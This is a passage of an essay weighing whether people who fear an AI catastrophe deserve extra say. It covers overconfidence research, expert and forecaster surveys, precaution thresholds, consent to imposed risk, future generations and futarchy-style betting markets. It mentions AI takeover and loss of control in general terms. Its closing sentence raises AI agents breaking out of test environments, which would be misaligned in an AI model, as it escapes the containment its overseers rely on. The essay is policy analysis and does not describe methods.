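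In Koriat's data, people tended to be surer of an answer when most others gave it too, whether or not it was correct. AI campaigners don't fit this pattern, because they strongly hold an unpopular view. Their confidence might come from evidence that other people lack, or they might be people who tend to be too sure of themselves.

### Strong views and overconfidence

Research on politics partly supports the less flattering explanation. Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015) used a survey that asked about 3,000 American adults about inflation and unemployment, and how sure they were of their answers. Those who were surer than their accuracy justified tended to have more extreme political views, identify more strongly with a party and vote more often. If overconfident people are more likely to take part, participation is a worse guide to knowledge than Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument implies.

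Fernbach and colleagues (2019) studied opposition to genetically modified food in the United States, France and Germany. They asked people how well they understood the subject and then gave them a science quiz. The strongest opponents rated their own understanding highest and scored lowest. The researchers found the same pattern for gene therapy, but not for climate change, where political loyalty may matter more than what people think they know.

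Light and colleagues (2022) extended the work to seven subjects on which scientists largely agree, including vaccines, nuclear power and evolution. Again, the people most opposed to the scientific view knew the least but rated their own knowledge highest. In one of the studies, participants could bet that they would score above average on a knowledge quiz, and those more strongly opposed to the scientific view tended to earn less.

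An observer who knew only that a minority held strong views and disagreed with scientists would have good reason to doubt those views. But these results don't apply well to AI, because the last two studies compared people's views with a scientific consensus, and there is no consensus about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

Among AI researchers, greater concern may even go with greater knowledge. The sceptics in Field's survey reported knowing less about AI safety, though the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. However, Field asked people to rate their own familiarity, and Fernbach and colleagues found ratings of this kind misleading. Some of the worried researchers may therefore have overrated themselves.

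### What AI specialists believe

Many of the people most alarmed about AI are specialists. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). More than half the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Campaigners who want a slowdown may therefore have a majority of specialists on their side.

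Specialists' estimates of the danger vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some researchers gave very high figures. An estimate of 20% is well above the median but not an outlier.

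Survey results depend heavily on who answers. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%. The surveys were more than two years apart, but people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are also likely to be worried already. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of researchers may instead include too many who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

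Similar percentages can also refer to very different events. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported that 272 surveyed experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have at least a 10% chance each of causing catastrophic harm within five years. But $100 billion in financial losses was enough to count as catastrophic. An expert could expect that much damage from cyberattacks and still agree with the sceptics about extinction.

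The general public's estimates seem much less reliable than the specialists'. In surveys linked to a large forecasting tournament, the median member of the public put existential risk at 5% with one wording of the question and at about 1 in 15 million with another. Voters whose estimates depend so heavily on wording may be little better than chance at judging this danger. That would strengthen the case for giving specialists more weight, including those who are not worried.

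### Shared arguments and social circles

Warnings from a hundred specialists would be strong evidence if each had reached their view independently, but many of the people who worry about AI have read the same few books and websites, work for the same organisations and know each other. Concern about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, and about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

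Hawthorne argues that people can debate a question thoroughly and still vote independently if each then follows her own judgement. They become less independent when they vote as a faction or adopt a leader's opinion. His versions of the jury theorem do not require complete independence, but a group becomes more reliable as its members judge more independently.

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler found a way to measure the loss in 1985. Suppose n people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Their average estimate is then as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

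**Equivalent number of independent people = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

If specialists' judgments have a correlation of 0.3, a hundred specialists provide about as much evidence as 3.3 independent ones, and adding thousands more barely changes that. Nobody knows the true correlation among people who worry about AI, so these numbers are only illustrative. But the calculation shows why the number of signatures on a list is a poor measure of the evidence behind it.

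In Ortoleva and Snowberg's model, people become overconfident because they make the same mistake of underestimating how much their sources overlap. If ten friends repeat an argument they all heard on the same podcast, a person may treat it as ten pieces of evidence and become far too sure.

The warnings of September 2026 show how hard it is to judge independence from outside. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon's announcement that he had left Anthropic prompted a series of other insiders to speak out. They plainly did not choose that week independently, but they may have reached their views separately years earlier and kept quiet until somebody else took the risk of going first. In that case, their statements are much more informative than the timing suggests.

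The sceptics' opinions overlap too. Superforecasters often learn the same methods, such as starting from how often similar events have happened in the past, and if those methods don't suit an unprecedented technology, they will all be wrong together. Ordinary voters may have no opinion of their own and assume that somebody would have acted if the danger were real. Condorcet assumed independent judges, so the odds of 3,000 to 1 don't apply to a majority of this kind.

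### What giving up pay proves

Some people have given up money because of their fears about AI, which is stronger evidence of their sincerity than talk alone. But sincere people can be wrong, as in 1844, when some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops unharvested because they expected the world to end that October.

Sincerity still matters, because an observer learns nothing from a warning that the speaker would have given whether or not the danger was real. Suppose a sincere researcher has a 60% chance of warning if the danger is real and a 30% chance if it isn't, while an insincere one always warns to get attention. If half of researchers are insincere, an observer who hears a warning should multiply her odds of real danger by only 1.23. If the researcher then gives up enough money to convince her that he is sincere, the multiplier rises to 2.

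No sacrifice can raise the warning's likelihood ratio above 2, because that is the ratio for the researcher's honest judgement. Someone who gave up £10 million would be no better informed than someone who gave up £1 million. The warning would justify raising an observer's estimate from 1% to about 2%.

An observer who updated on each resignation and ignored the people who stayed would end up too alarmed. Thousands of colleagues had access to much of the same information and kept their jobs. That is weak evidence of safety, since they are paid to stay and some, like Evan Hubinger, stay although they are very worried. Sacrifice can also make people more stubborn, because it is painful to admit that one gave up a career for a mistake.

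### The forecasting record

Past forecasts are a better test of reliability than strong conviction. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked in teams and had incentives to be accurate and to persuade each other. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports that the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%.

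Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Scores reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
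| Scores reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were less surprised. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column makes the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. That calculation assumes the four results are independent, but the same improvements in language models produced them all. If they amount to a single surprise, it is fairer to compare the average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, which favor the experts by about two and a half to one. That is useful evidence, but not decisive.

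Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more so. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture.

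Later forecasts show the same pattern for AI. Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

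Some of the people most worried about AI have forecast its progress well. Todd reports that progress has been 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, although most readers would have found it extreme. Its authors have also been fairly willing to change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that they moved their forecasts of human-level AI later during 2025 and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026.

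Superforecasters have moved towards the experts' view. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that repeated a question from nine months earlier, asking panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20. The two groups now expect AI that outperforms skilled professionals at almost all desk work at about the same time, with medians of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, assuming it arrives this century.

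### Fast progress and catastrophe

A sceptic can accept this record and reply that foreseeing fast progress does not show an ability to foresee catastrophe. Someone who correctly predicted in 1900 that aeroplanes would soon cross oceans would not have shown that she could predict the number of crashes.

The tournament offers some support for this reply. The institute found no significant correlation between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk, so the accuracy scores give no reason to favour the more worried participants' judgement about catastrophe. However, the scores covered nuclear weapons and renewable energy as well as AI, so they might hide a correlation that holds only for AI questions. Longterm Wiki reports that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, but that skill is different from predicting what AI will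 do.

AI has also changed society more slowly than it has improved on tests. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Anyone who had inferred from rapidly rising test scores that the economy would soon be unrecognisable would have been wrong. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration relied on this kind of gap when they argued that the world usually changes slowly.

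The reply goes too far if it treats the speed of progress as irrelevant. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their estimates without either assumption, and the median forecasts of four leading AI models on a similar question:

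| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts think a catastrophe this century would be five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, so anyone who expected slow progress and now sees that she was wrong should worry more. But a typical expert who became certain of rapid progress would only double her overall estimate, from 5% to 10%. She would still think such a catastrophe unlikely, and many events that killed a tenth of humanity would not cause extinction.

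The AI models' higher estimates are interesting because the best models now forecast ordinary events about as well as superforecasters. But they aren't four new, independent opinions, because companies train the models on much of the same text, including writing about AI risk. Alexander (2026) adds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still have to find out how much of this skill carries over to less ordinary questions. The same uncertainty applies to human forecasters, because nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

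How much a sceptic should change her mind depends on why she was sceptical. Suppose her estimate of 0.12% came from a 20% chance of rapid progress and a 0.6% chance that rapid progress would end in catastrophe. If she now accepts that progress will be rapid, her estimate rises to 0.6%. In the town where a slowdown was worthwhile if the risk exceeded 1%, she would still vote against it. The worried specialists' forecasts of how fast AI will improve now deserve some extra weight, but she disagrees with them mostly about what happens afterwards, and neither side has yet had the chance to prove reliable on that.

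## Fear, precaution and consent as grounds for deferring to a minority

People who fear an AI catastrophe may have claims on the majority even if their convictions don't entitle them to extra votes. They suffer from the fear itself, they could be right about an enormous danger, and they never agreed to take the risk. Some also say they speak for future people, who cannot vote.

### Whether fear counts as a harm

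Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, asked readers to imagine directing environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. A natural substance contaminates the drinking water, and every resident believes it may explain the town's high cancer rate. Each is willing to pay $1,000 a year to remove it. Ten of the world's best risk assessors, including several from a campaign group against environmental cancer, test the substance and find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The director explains this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents distrust all government officials and remain frightened.

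Portney asked whether removing the substance would bring yearly benefits of $1 million, nothing or something in between. Economists usually measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, which gives $1 million. But the residents think they are buying protection from cancer, and a treatment plant can't provide that if the water doesn't cause cancer. Suppose each would pay $900 for protection and $100 for peace of mind. If the assessors are right, the plant would provide only peace of mind, worth $100,000 a year.

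Peace of mind is still a real benefit. *Mad Cows, Terrorism and Junk Food* (2008) models well-being as depending on both perceived and actual risks, partly because perceived risks cause mental suffering. In the model, the government can also spend money on information to correct people's mistakes. This may be cheaper than removing a harmless substance, but Portney's director has already tried to inform people.

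The residents may also be more reasonable than they appear. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. The chemical would give five of them cancer, but researchers could not distinguish the increase from chance. He adds that when experts give an exact figure for a risk, the possibility that they are wrong may be the largest part of the danger for everyone else.

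*Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) compares two directors who both want to do their best for the residents. A populist director judges policies by the residents' beliefs, so he pays for the clean-up. A paternalistic director judges by his own beliefs, but he may pay for it too, because he has to consider their response. For example, if each resident spends $400 a year on bottled water and a treatment plant would cost $300 per resident, the paternalistic director may think both are a waste of money and still build the plant because it wastes less.

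A government that thought fears about AI were exaggerated could reason the same way. If hospitals were refusing to use helpful diagnostic software, a testing scheme that officials considered unnecessary might still be worth its cost if it reassured the hospitals.

Fear is a weaker argument when only a minority is afraid. In Happyville, everyone wants the plant and is willing to pay for it. If only 100 of the 1,000 residents were frightened, the other 900 would be paying for something they considered useless. In the town that voted on slowing down AI, the 100 residents would lose 90 units in total from a slowdown if the sceptics' estimate was right. To make up for that, the ten worried residents would each have to gain 9 units in peace of mind. That is nearly half of the 19 units that a slowdown was worth to each of them on their own estimate of the danger. They would gain much less peace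 of mind if they expected other countries to carry on.

In a second question, Portney supposed that a company had put the substance in the water and that a survey showed residents would pay $1,000 each to remove it. Should a court order the company to pay $1 million a year, even though the assessors still found no evidence of harm? It is much easier to justify letting people buy their own peace of mind than charging others for it. AI campaigners would share the losses from a halt, but they too are asking many unwilling people to bear them.

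### Answering fear or correcting it

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that mental shortcuts and social pressures make the public overestimate many dangers. He wanted experts insulated from politics to regulate risks by comparing costs with benefits. He thought a democracy should respond to its citizens' values but not to their mistakes.

In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied that fears often express values. People tend to see risks in ways that fit their picture of a good society, which the paper calls *cultural cognition*. People who admire free enterprise tend to think industry is safe, while people who think industry causes inequality tend to find it dangerous. Experts who dismiss such fears are therefore overriding people's values along with their mistakes. But Kahan and colleagues also suggested that this might be the best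 defence of Sunstein's plan, because it would keep the law out of a bitter fight over whose way of life is better.

A later experiment by Kahan and others showed how hard it can be to correct such beliefs. Participants read a small table of results from an invented study and judged what the results showed. When the study was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics. When it was about gun control and crime, being good with numbers helped much more if the correct answer suited their politics.

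Sunstein (2006) answered in *Misfearing* that cultural cognition is itself a product of people's limited ability to reason about risk. Kahan and Slovic (2006) responded in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's perceptions as failures of reasoning. They conceded that this commitment does not require respecting every perception, however mistaken.

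Neither position does much to settle the dispute about AI. Sunstein's plan works best when experts broadly agree, as they do in Happyville, but AI researchers' estimates of the danger range from almost nothing to very high. Letting them decide might not favour the sceptics, since the median estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey is well above the 1% at which a slowdown became worthwhile in the town. Sunstein also counts neglecting a serious danger as a mistake, so his argument gives no special protection to people who aren't worried.

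The cultural account could help campaigners win respect, but it could also seriously weaken their case. If their fear mainly expressed a dislike of powerful technology companies, a government might give that dislike some weight as a value. But it would have less reason to treat the fear as a warning, which is how they want it treated.

### How easily news coverage creates alarm

If governments paid to relieve fear, anyone who wanted a policy would have a reason to frighten people. A company could warn of foreign domination as easily as a campaigner could warn of extinction. How serious this problem is depends partly on how easily people become alarmed.

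Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in the United Kingdom and the rest were in the United States. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

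The headlines about catastrophe slightly raised people's ratings of how capable AI was of causing such disasters, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but that increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. People still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

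These results suggest that a few alarming articles do not turn most readers into campaigners. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise wrote in 2025 that communication centred on existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. But five headlines are very different from months of coverage, and the experiments long predate the warnings of September 2026. An average can also hide the changes that matter most for an intense minority. A quarter-point rise could mean that everyone became slightly more worried, or that one person in eight moved up by two points and the rest did not change.

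Critics also fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of this. In their second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline significant, and the effect did not appear in the third experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is evidence about individuals, and that institutions might still neglect present harms when they allocate money, expertise and regulators' attention. An agency with 50 inspectors, for example, may not have enough staff to investigate both kinds of harm.

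### Acting on a small chance of being right

The majority might also have a reason to slow down AI without accepting the minority's estimate, because one mistake would be much more expensive than the other. In the town, a slowdown was worth 1,900 units if the worried group's estimate of 20% was right and cost 90 units if the sceptics' estimate of 0.1% was right. If q is the chance that the worried group is right, a slowdown is worthwhile when:

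**q × 1,900 > (1 − q) × 90**

This is true whenever q is more than 90 ÷ 1,990, or about 4.5%. So a voter who thought the worried group was 95% likely to be wrong should still support the slowdown.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) similarly argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A hospital emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price thinks scientists and journals that dismiss the danger from AI overlook how much worse it would be to miss a real danger than to raise a false alarm.

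His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

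Price suggests 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. He concludes that the bar for taking the danger seriously is extremely low. But halting an industry costs much more than funding research into a remote danger, so a halt needs a higher probability to justify it.

A sceptic can object that her estimate of 0.1% already allows for the possibility that the worried group is right. If so, the calculation gives her no new reason to slow down. But to hold that estimate, she must be at least 99.5% sure that the worried group is wrong, because a 0.5% chance that 20% is the right estimate would account for the full 0.1%. That much confidence is hard to justify when many of the group's members are specialists.

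There is also a reason to treat the 4.5% figure as a guide rather than a rule. Hansson points out that the usual argument for choosing the option with the best expected result is that good and bad luck even out over many decisions. A government can rely on this when it sets seat belt rules, but not when one possible result is that everyone dies, because there would be no later decisions to offset the loss.

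### False alarms and the cost of delay

If a small chance of a huge disaster is enough to justify action, people can get their way by inventing huge disasters. Philosophers call the extreme version *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands money and threatens harm so vast that even a minuscule chance of it seems to justify paying. Price accepts that the problem is real, but replies that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning, and that estimates of the danger from AI are far from tiny.

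The second part of this reply is not enough, because anyone can claim a probability of 20%. Suppose 100 groups each warn the town of a different disaster, and every resident would lose 1 unit to prevent each one. If the town listened to them all, each resident would lose 100 units, as much as in the disaster itself. With the example's numbers, the town should act only on the kinds of warning that are right at least 1 time in 22. Expertise is therefore the important part of Price's reply. A warning from many AI researchers may well meet that standard, while most predictions of the end of the world do not.

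The 4.5% figure also depends on how much a slowdown costs. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases soon will think that the cost is far more than 1 unit each:

| Cost of a slowdown to each person | Gain to the town if the worried group is right | Loss to the town if the sceptics are right | Chance of being right that the worried group needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 units | 1,980 | 10 | 0.5% |
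| 1 unit | 1,900 | 90 | 4.5% |
| 5 units | 1,500 | 490 | 25% |
| 10 units | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |

Precaution is therefore a strong argument for measures that sacrifice little and a much weaker one for a long halt. Opponents of a halt can use the same argument. If there is a small chance that delay would let a dictatorship dominate the world, the possible loss is enormous, and precaution might require building AI faster.

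One response is to decide in advance which side has to prove its case. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence may not be an evolutionary advantage in the long run, so people who want to create more of it should have to show that the risks are manageable. It does not conclude that governments should ban such AI. Hansson notes that science normally puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that something exists, but that policymakers would be wrong to ignore every sign of danger that falls short of scientific proof. In his example, a person checks a revolver and says he knows it isn't loaded. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse.

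The example works because nothing is lost by not pulling the trigger. Most people would agree that a company should have to justify a danger it creates for everyone else. But if delay would also cause deaths, assigning the burden of proof to one side decides much of the dispute before anyone has examined the evidence.

### Imposing a risk on people who object

Even if the expected benefits of AI justify the danger, the majority may have no right to impose that danger on people who refuse it. People in the minority estimate that the other residents are exposing them and their children to a 20% chance of disaster without their consent. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely a rights violation must be before imposing the risk of it also violates someone's rights.

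Nobody has found a convincing way to decide how likely a harm must be before imposing the risk violates someone's rights. *Risk Ethics* observes that most people would condemn driving with a 1 in 10 chance of hitting a pedestrian but accept a chance of 1 in a billion. If people had a right against even the smallest risk, nobody could drive. Yet, as Nozick noted, the natural rights tradition treats stealing even a penny as a violation, so it provides no obvious reason to ignore small probabilities when it does not ignore small harms.

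Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. Hansson argues that this would produce a society of stalemates, in which you could stop me from driving through your town and I could stop you from heating your house with coal. A veto helps even less when every option is dangerous. A campaigner could block further AI development, but a patient who expected AI to find a cure could veto a halt.

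A veto would also require a rule about whose estimate of the risk counts. If each person could use her own, anyone frightened enough of a project could stop it, and strong belief would carry far more power than extra votes would give it. If only the majority's estimate counted, the majority would be judging a dispute to which it was a party.

Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave an estimate of 0.12%, or about 1 in 800, which is still high by the usual standards for imposed risks. According to Hansson, people who propose a level below which a deadly risk is too small to matter usually choose 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and hardly anyone suggests more than 1 in 10,000. A risk above that level may still be acceptable. Americans, for example, have roughly a 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a traffic accident, and most think cars are worth it. But a 1 in 800 risk is large enough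 that the people who create it owe everyone else an explanation.

*Risk Ethics* contrasts two principles for deciding when such a risk is acceptable. The *collectivist* principle allows a risk if the total benefits outweigh it. The *individualist* principle allows it only if the benefits outweigh the risk for each person exposed. Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. Sending in the only repairman would give him a 90% chance of dying, while releasing the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance, killing about ten of them. The collectivist principle favours sending the repairman, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him.

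The two principles agree in the town's vote on AI because everyone faces the same danger and would receive the same benefit. Unlike the repairman, the minority can't complain that the others are sacrificing it for their own benefit. In practice, the benefits of AI will be less equal, and people who expect little from it have a stronger complaint.

Compensation can sometimes justify imposing a risk without consent. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers this approach, in which others may sometimes override a person's right not to be put at risk. A factory can pay its neighbours for the danger, or pay their families after an accident. Nobody could pay compensation after human extinction. A company could pay people in advance, but it would have to pay billions of them, and a price that sceptics would accept would be far too low for campaigners.

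### A right to justification

A better interpretation of the consent argument is that people have a right to a justification when others put their lives at risk. A government that allowed development to continue would have to tell the minority how large it thinks the risk is, what benefits it expects, and why it could not get most of those benefits more safely. The minority could challenge this justification, but remaining unconvinced would not be enough to block the decision.

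This right is more than a formality. If officials never made an estimate, or relied entirely on the companies' word, the campaigners would have a legitimate grievance even if AI later proved safe. In the same way, a driver who closes her eyes at a junction wrongs her passengers even if nothing hits the car.

The appeal to consent also changes who has to explain themselves. No electorate has voted to accept a 0.12% chance of catastrophe, and companies rather than voters make most of the important decisions about advanced AI. *The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to the democratic principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. The paper mainly discusses systems that influence things like loans and university admissions, but the principle applies even more clearly to a system that might kill people. On this view, anyone can object that they did not consent, including people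 who think the danger is small.

Human rights law offers a possible basis for such a claim. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the right to life as the starting point for regulating existential threats from AI, because people need to be alive to enjoy their other rights. It also recognises that AI can protect human rights, for example by helping to control disease outbreaks. A state that took the right to life seriously would therefore have to consider the people a halt might kill as well as those it might save.

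### Speaking for people who cannot vote

Future people have a stake in AI policy but no vote on it. If a disaster left humanity alive but permanently worse off, many generations would suffer from a decision they had no part in. Campaigners who ask voters to consider these people are not claiming that their own strong feelings entitle them to extra influence.

This argument can work even if the sceptics are right about the odds. Suppose that counting future people makes the disaster ten times as bad, a loss of 1,000 units per resident instead of 100, while each resident still loses 1 unit from a slowdown. The slowdown is then worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, which is exactly the sceptics' estimate. If future people were given any more weight, sceptics would have to support the slowdown without raising their estimate of the risk.

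The calculation assumes that delay would do little harm to future people. That is plausible if they get the same technology a few years later, but not if a war or pandemic that AI could have prevented destroys civilisation in the meantime. Many people also deny that extinction deprives those who are never born of anything.

Children are an easier case than unborn generations because they already exist. Most of today's children could live through the second half of the century, but they can't vote on decisions that will affect them for much longer than they will affect the average voter. A majority that rejected every argument about unborn generations would still have to take children's interests seriously.

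Deciding who should speak for future people is much harder. If a court appoints a bad guardian for a child, a judge can remove the guardian, and the child can complain later. Future people can't dismiss anyone who claims to represent them today. If each of them had a vote that someone now alive could cast, whoever controlled those votes would outvote the entire living population, by more than a thousand to one on the rough estimate of 10 trillion future lives.

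Several groups could claim those votes. A PauseAI member could say that future people want to be born into a world that humans still control. An investor could say that future people would never forgive us for delaying a cure for ageing. Someone who favours replacing humanity with AI could claim to speak for the machines.

Most of these spokespeople would agree that future lives should go well, but they disagree about whether a halt would help. Speaking for future people gives none of them better evidence on that question. A campaigner can fairly ask the majority to weigh the interests of people who have no vote, but those people's imagined agreement with her isn't evidence that AI is likely to kill everyone.

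## Procedures that handle beliefs and interests separately

A ballot combines what a voter wants with what she expects to happen. A democracy would have to ask about wants and expectations separately to count the valley residents' losses without also counting a mistaken fear about the concrete. Voters or their representatives could decide how much a lost home matters, and somebody else could estimate whether the dam will burst, but it would be difficult to decide who should make that estimate.

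### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, proposed giving the job to a betting market. Voters would decide what they want, and traders would work out how to get it. Hanson named this form of government *futarchy*. For the dam, it would work as follows:

1. Elected representatives define a welfare score from 0 to 1 and decide what counts towards it, such as incomes, lifespans and lost homes.
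2. Somebody proposes the dam, perhaps for a fee.
3. Traders bet on what the score will be if the town builds the dam. In a second market, they bet on what it will be if the town doesn't.
4. If the price is clearly higher in the first market, say 0.62 against 0.60, the town builds the dam. It cancels all bets in the second market and returns the money.
5. Officials later measure welfare and pay the traders according to the result.

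The residents who would lose their homes would ask their representatives to weight lost homes heavily in the score. The voters who expect the dam to burst would bet on a low score. They would make money if right and lose it if wrong, so anyone who was frightened but had no special knowledge of concrete would have a reason not to bet.

Hanson's main evidence is that markets have a good forecasting record. Betting markets came closer than major polls to the results of American presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, and they beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales in six of eight cases.

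Futarchy would not solve Dahl's problem, though, because a majority of representatives could leave lost homes out of the score. Hanson's suggestion of adding up the square roots of different groups' incomes would help a little, because a given loss would then lower the score more when it fell on a poorer group. Representatives could also cheat by writing a policy into the score, for example by awarding a huge number of points if a certain road gets built. Hanson would let courts forbid this, and he thinks that at worst the country would return to something like ordinary democracy.

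The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), objects that the prices show what tends to accompany a policy rather than what the policy would cause. Suppose traders think a government would halt AI development only after discovering something terrible. They will then bet that welfare will be low if there is a halt, even if they think the halt itself would help. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that this bias can occur, but says it arises when decision-makers can learn something new after traders have set the price. He therefore proposes announcing the timing of each decision just beforehand and letting insiders trade.

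### Why betting fails for extinction

A bet on human extinction has a simpler flaw, which is that nobody can collect if it happens. Suppose rapid AI development would produce a welfare score of 0.70 if humanity survived, but had a 20% chance of causing extinction, which scores 0. Slower development would safely produce 0.60. The expected score from rapid development is 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56, so slower development is better. But traders can collect only if humanity survives, so they would price rapid development at 0.70. The market would therefore favour rapid development even if every trader believed in the 20% risk.

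*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests that the big betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi have no market on human extinction largely because anyone could safely bet against it.

Two people can get round the problem if the sceptic pays first and the worried person repays a larger sum later, provided everyone is still alive. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes a private bet of €10,000 on AI extinction, which commenters compared to taking out a loan. Because such bets work like loans, they reveal little about distant risks. Someone who gives extinction by 2100 a 20% chance should be willing to repay up to €1.25 for each euro she receives. Over 74 years, that is only about 0.3% a year in extra interest, so her need for cash would matter far more than her fear of AI.

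In *Refuge Markets*, Hanson also proposed trading tickets to a shelter, such as a mine stocked with food and continuously occupied by people able to rebuild. The price would rise as a disaster became more likely, while ticket holders could still sell. *Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that ticket prices are informative only about disasters that a shelter would help people survive. Those might include a pandemic, but a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone could presumably find the shelter.

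*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* points out that traders who overestimate the risk of extinction gradually lose their money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. The paper recommends betting on survivable near misses instead. For AI, traders could bet on how often AI agents will break out of test environments, although they might still disagree about how much such incidents reveal about the risk of extinction.

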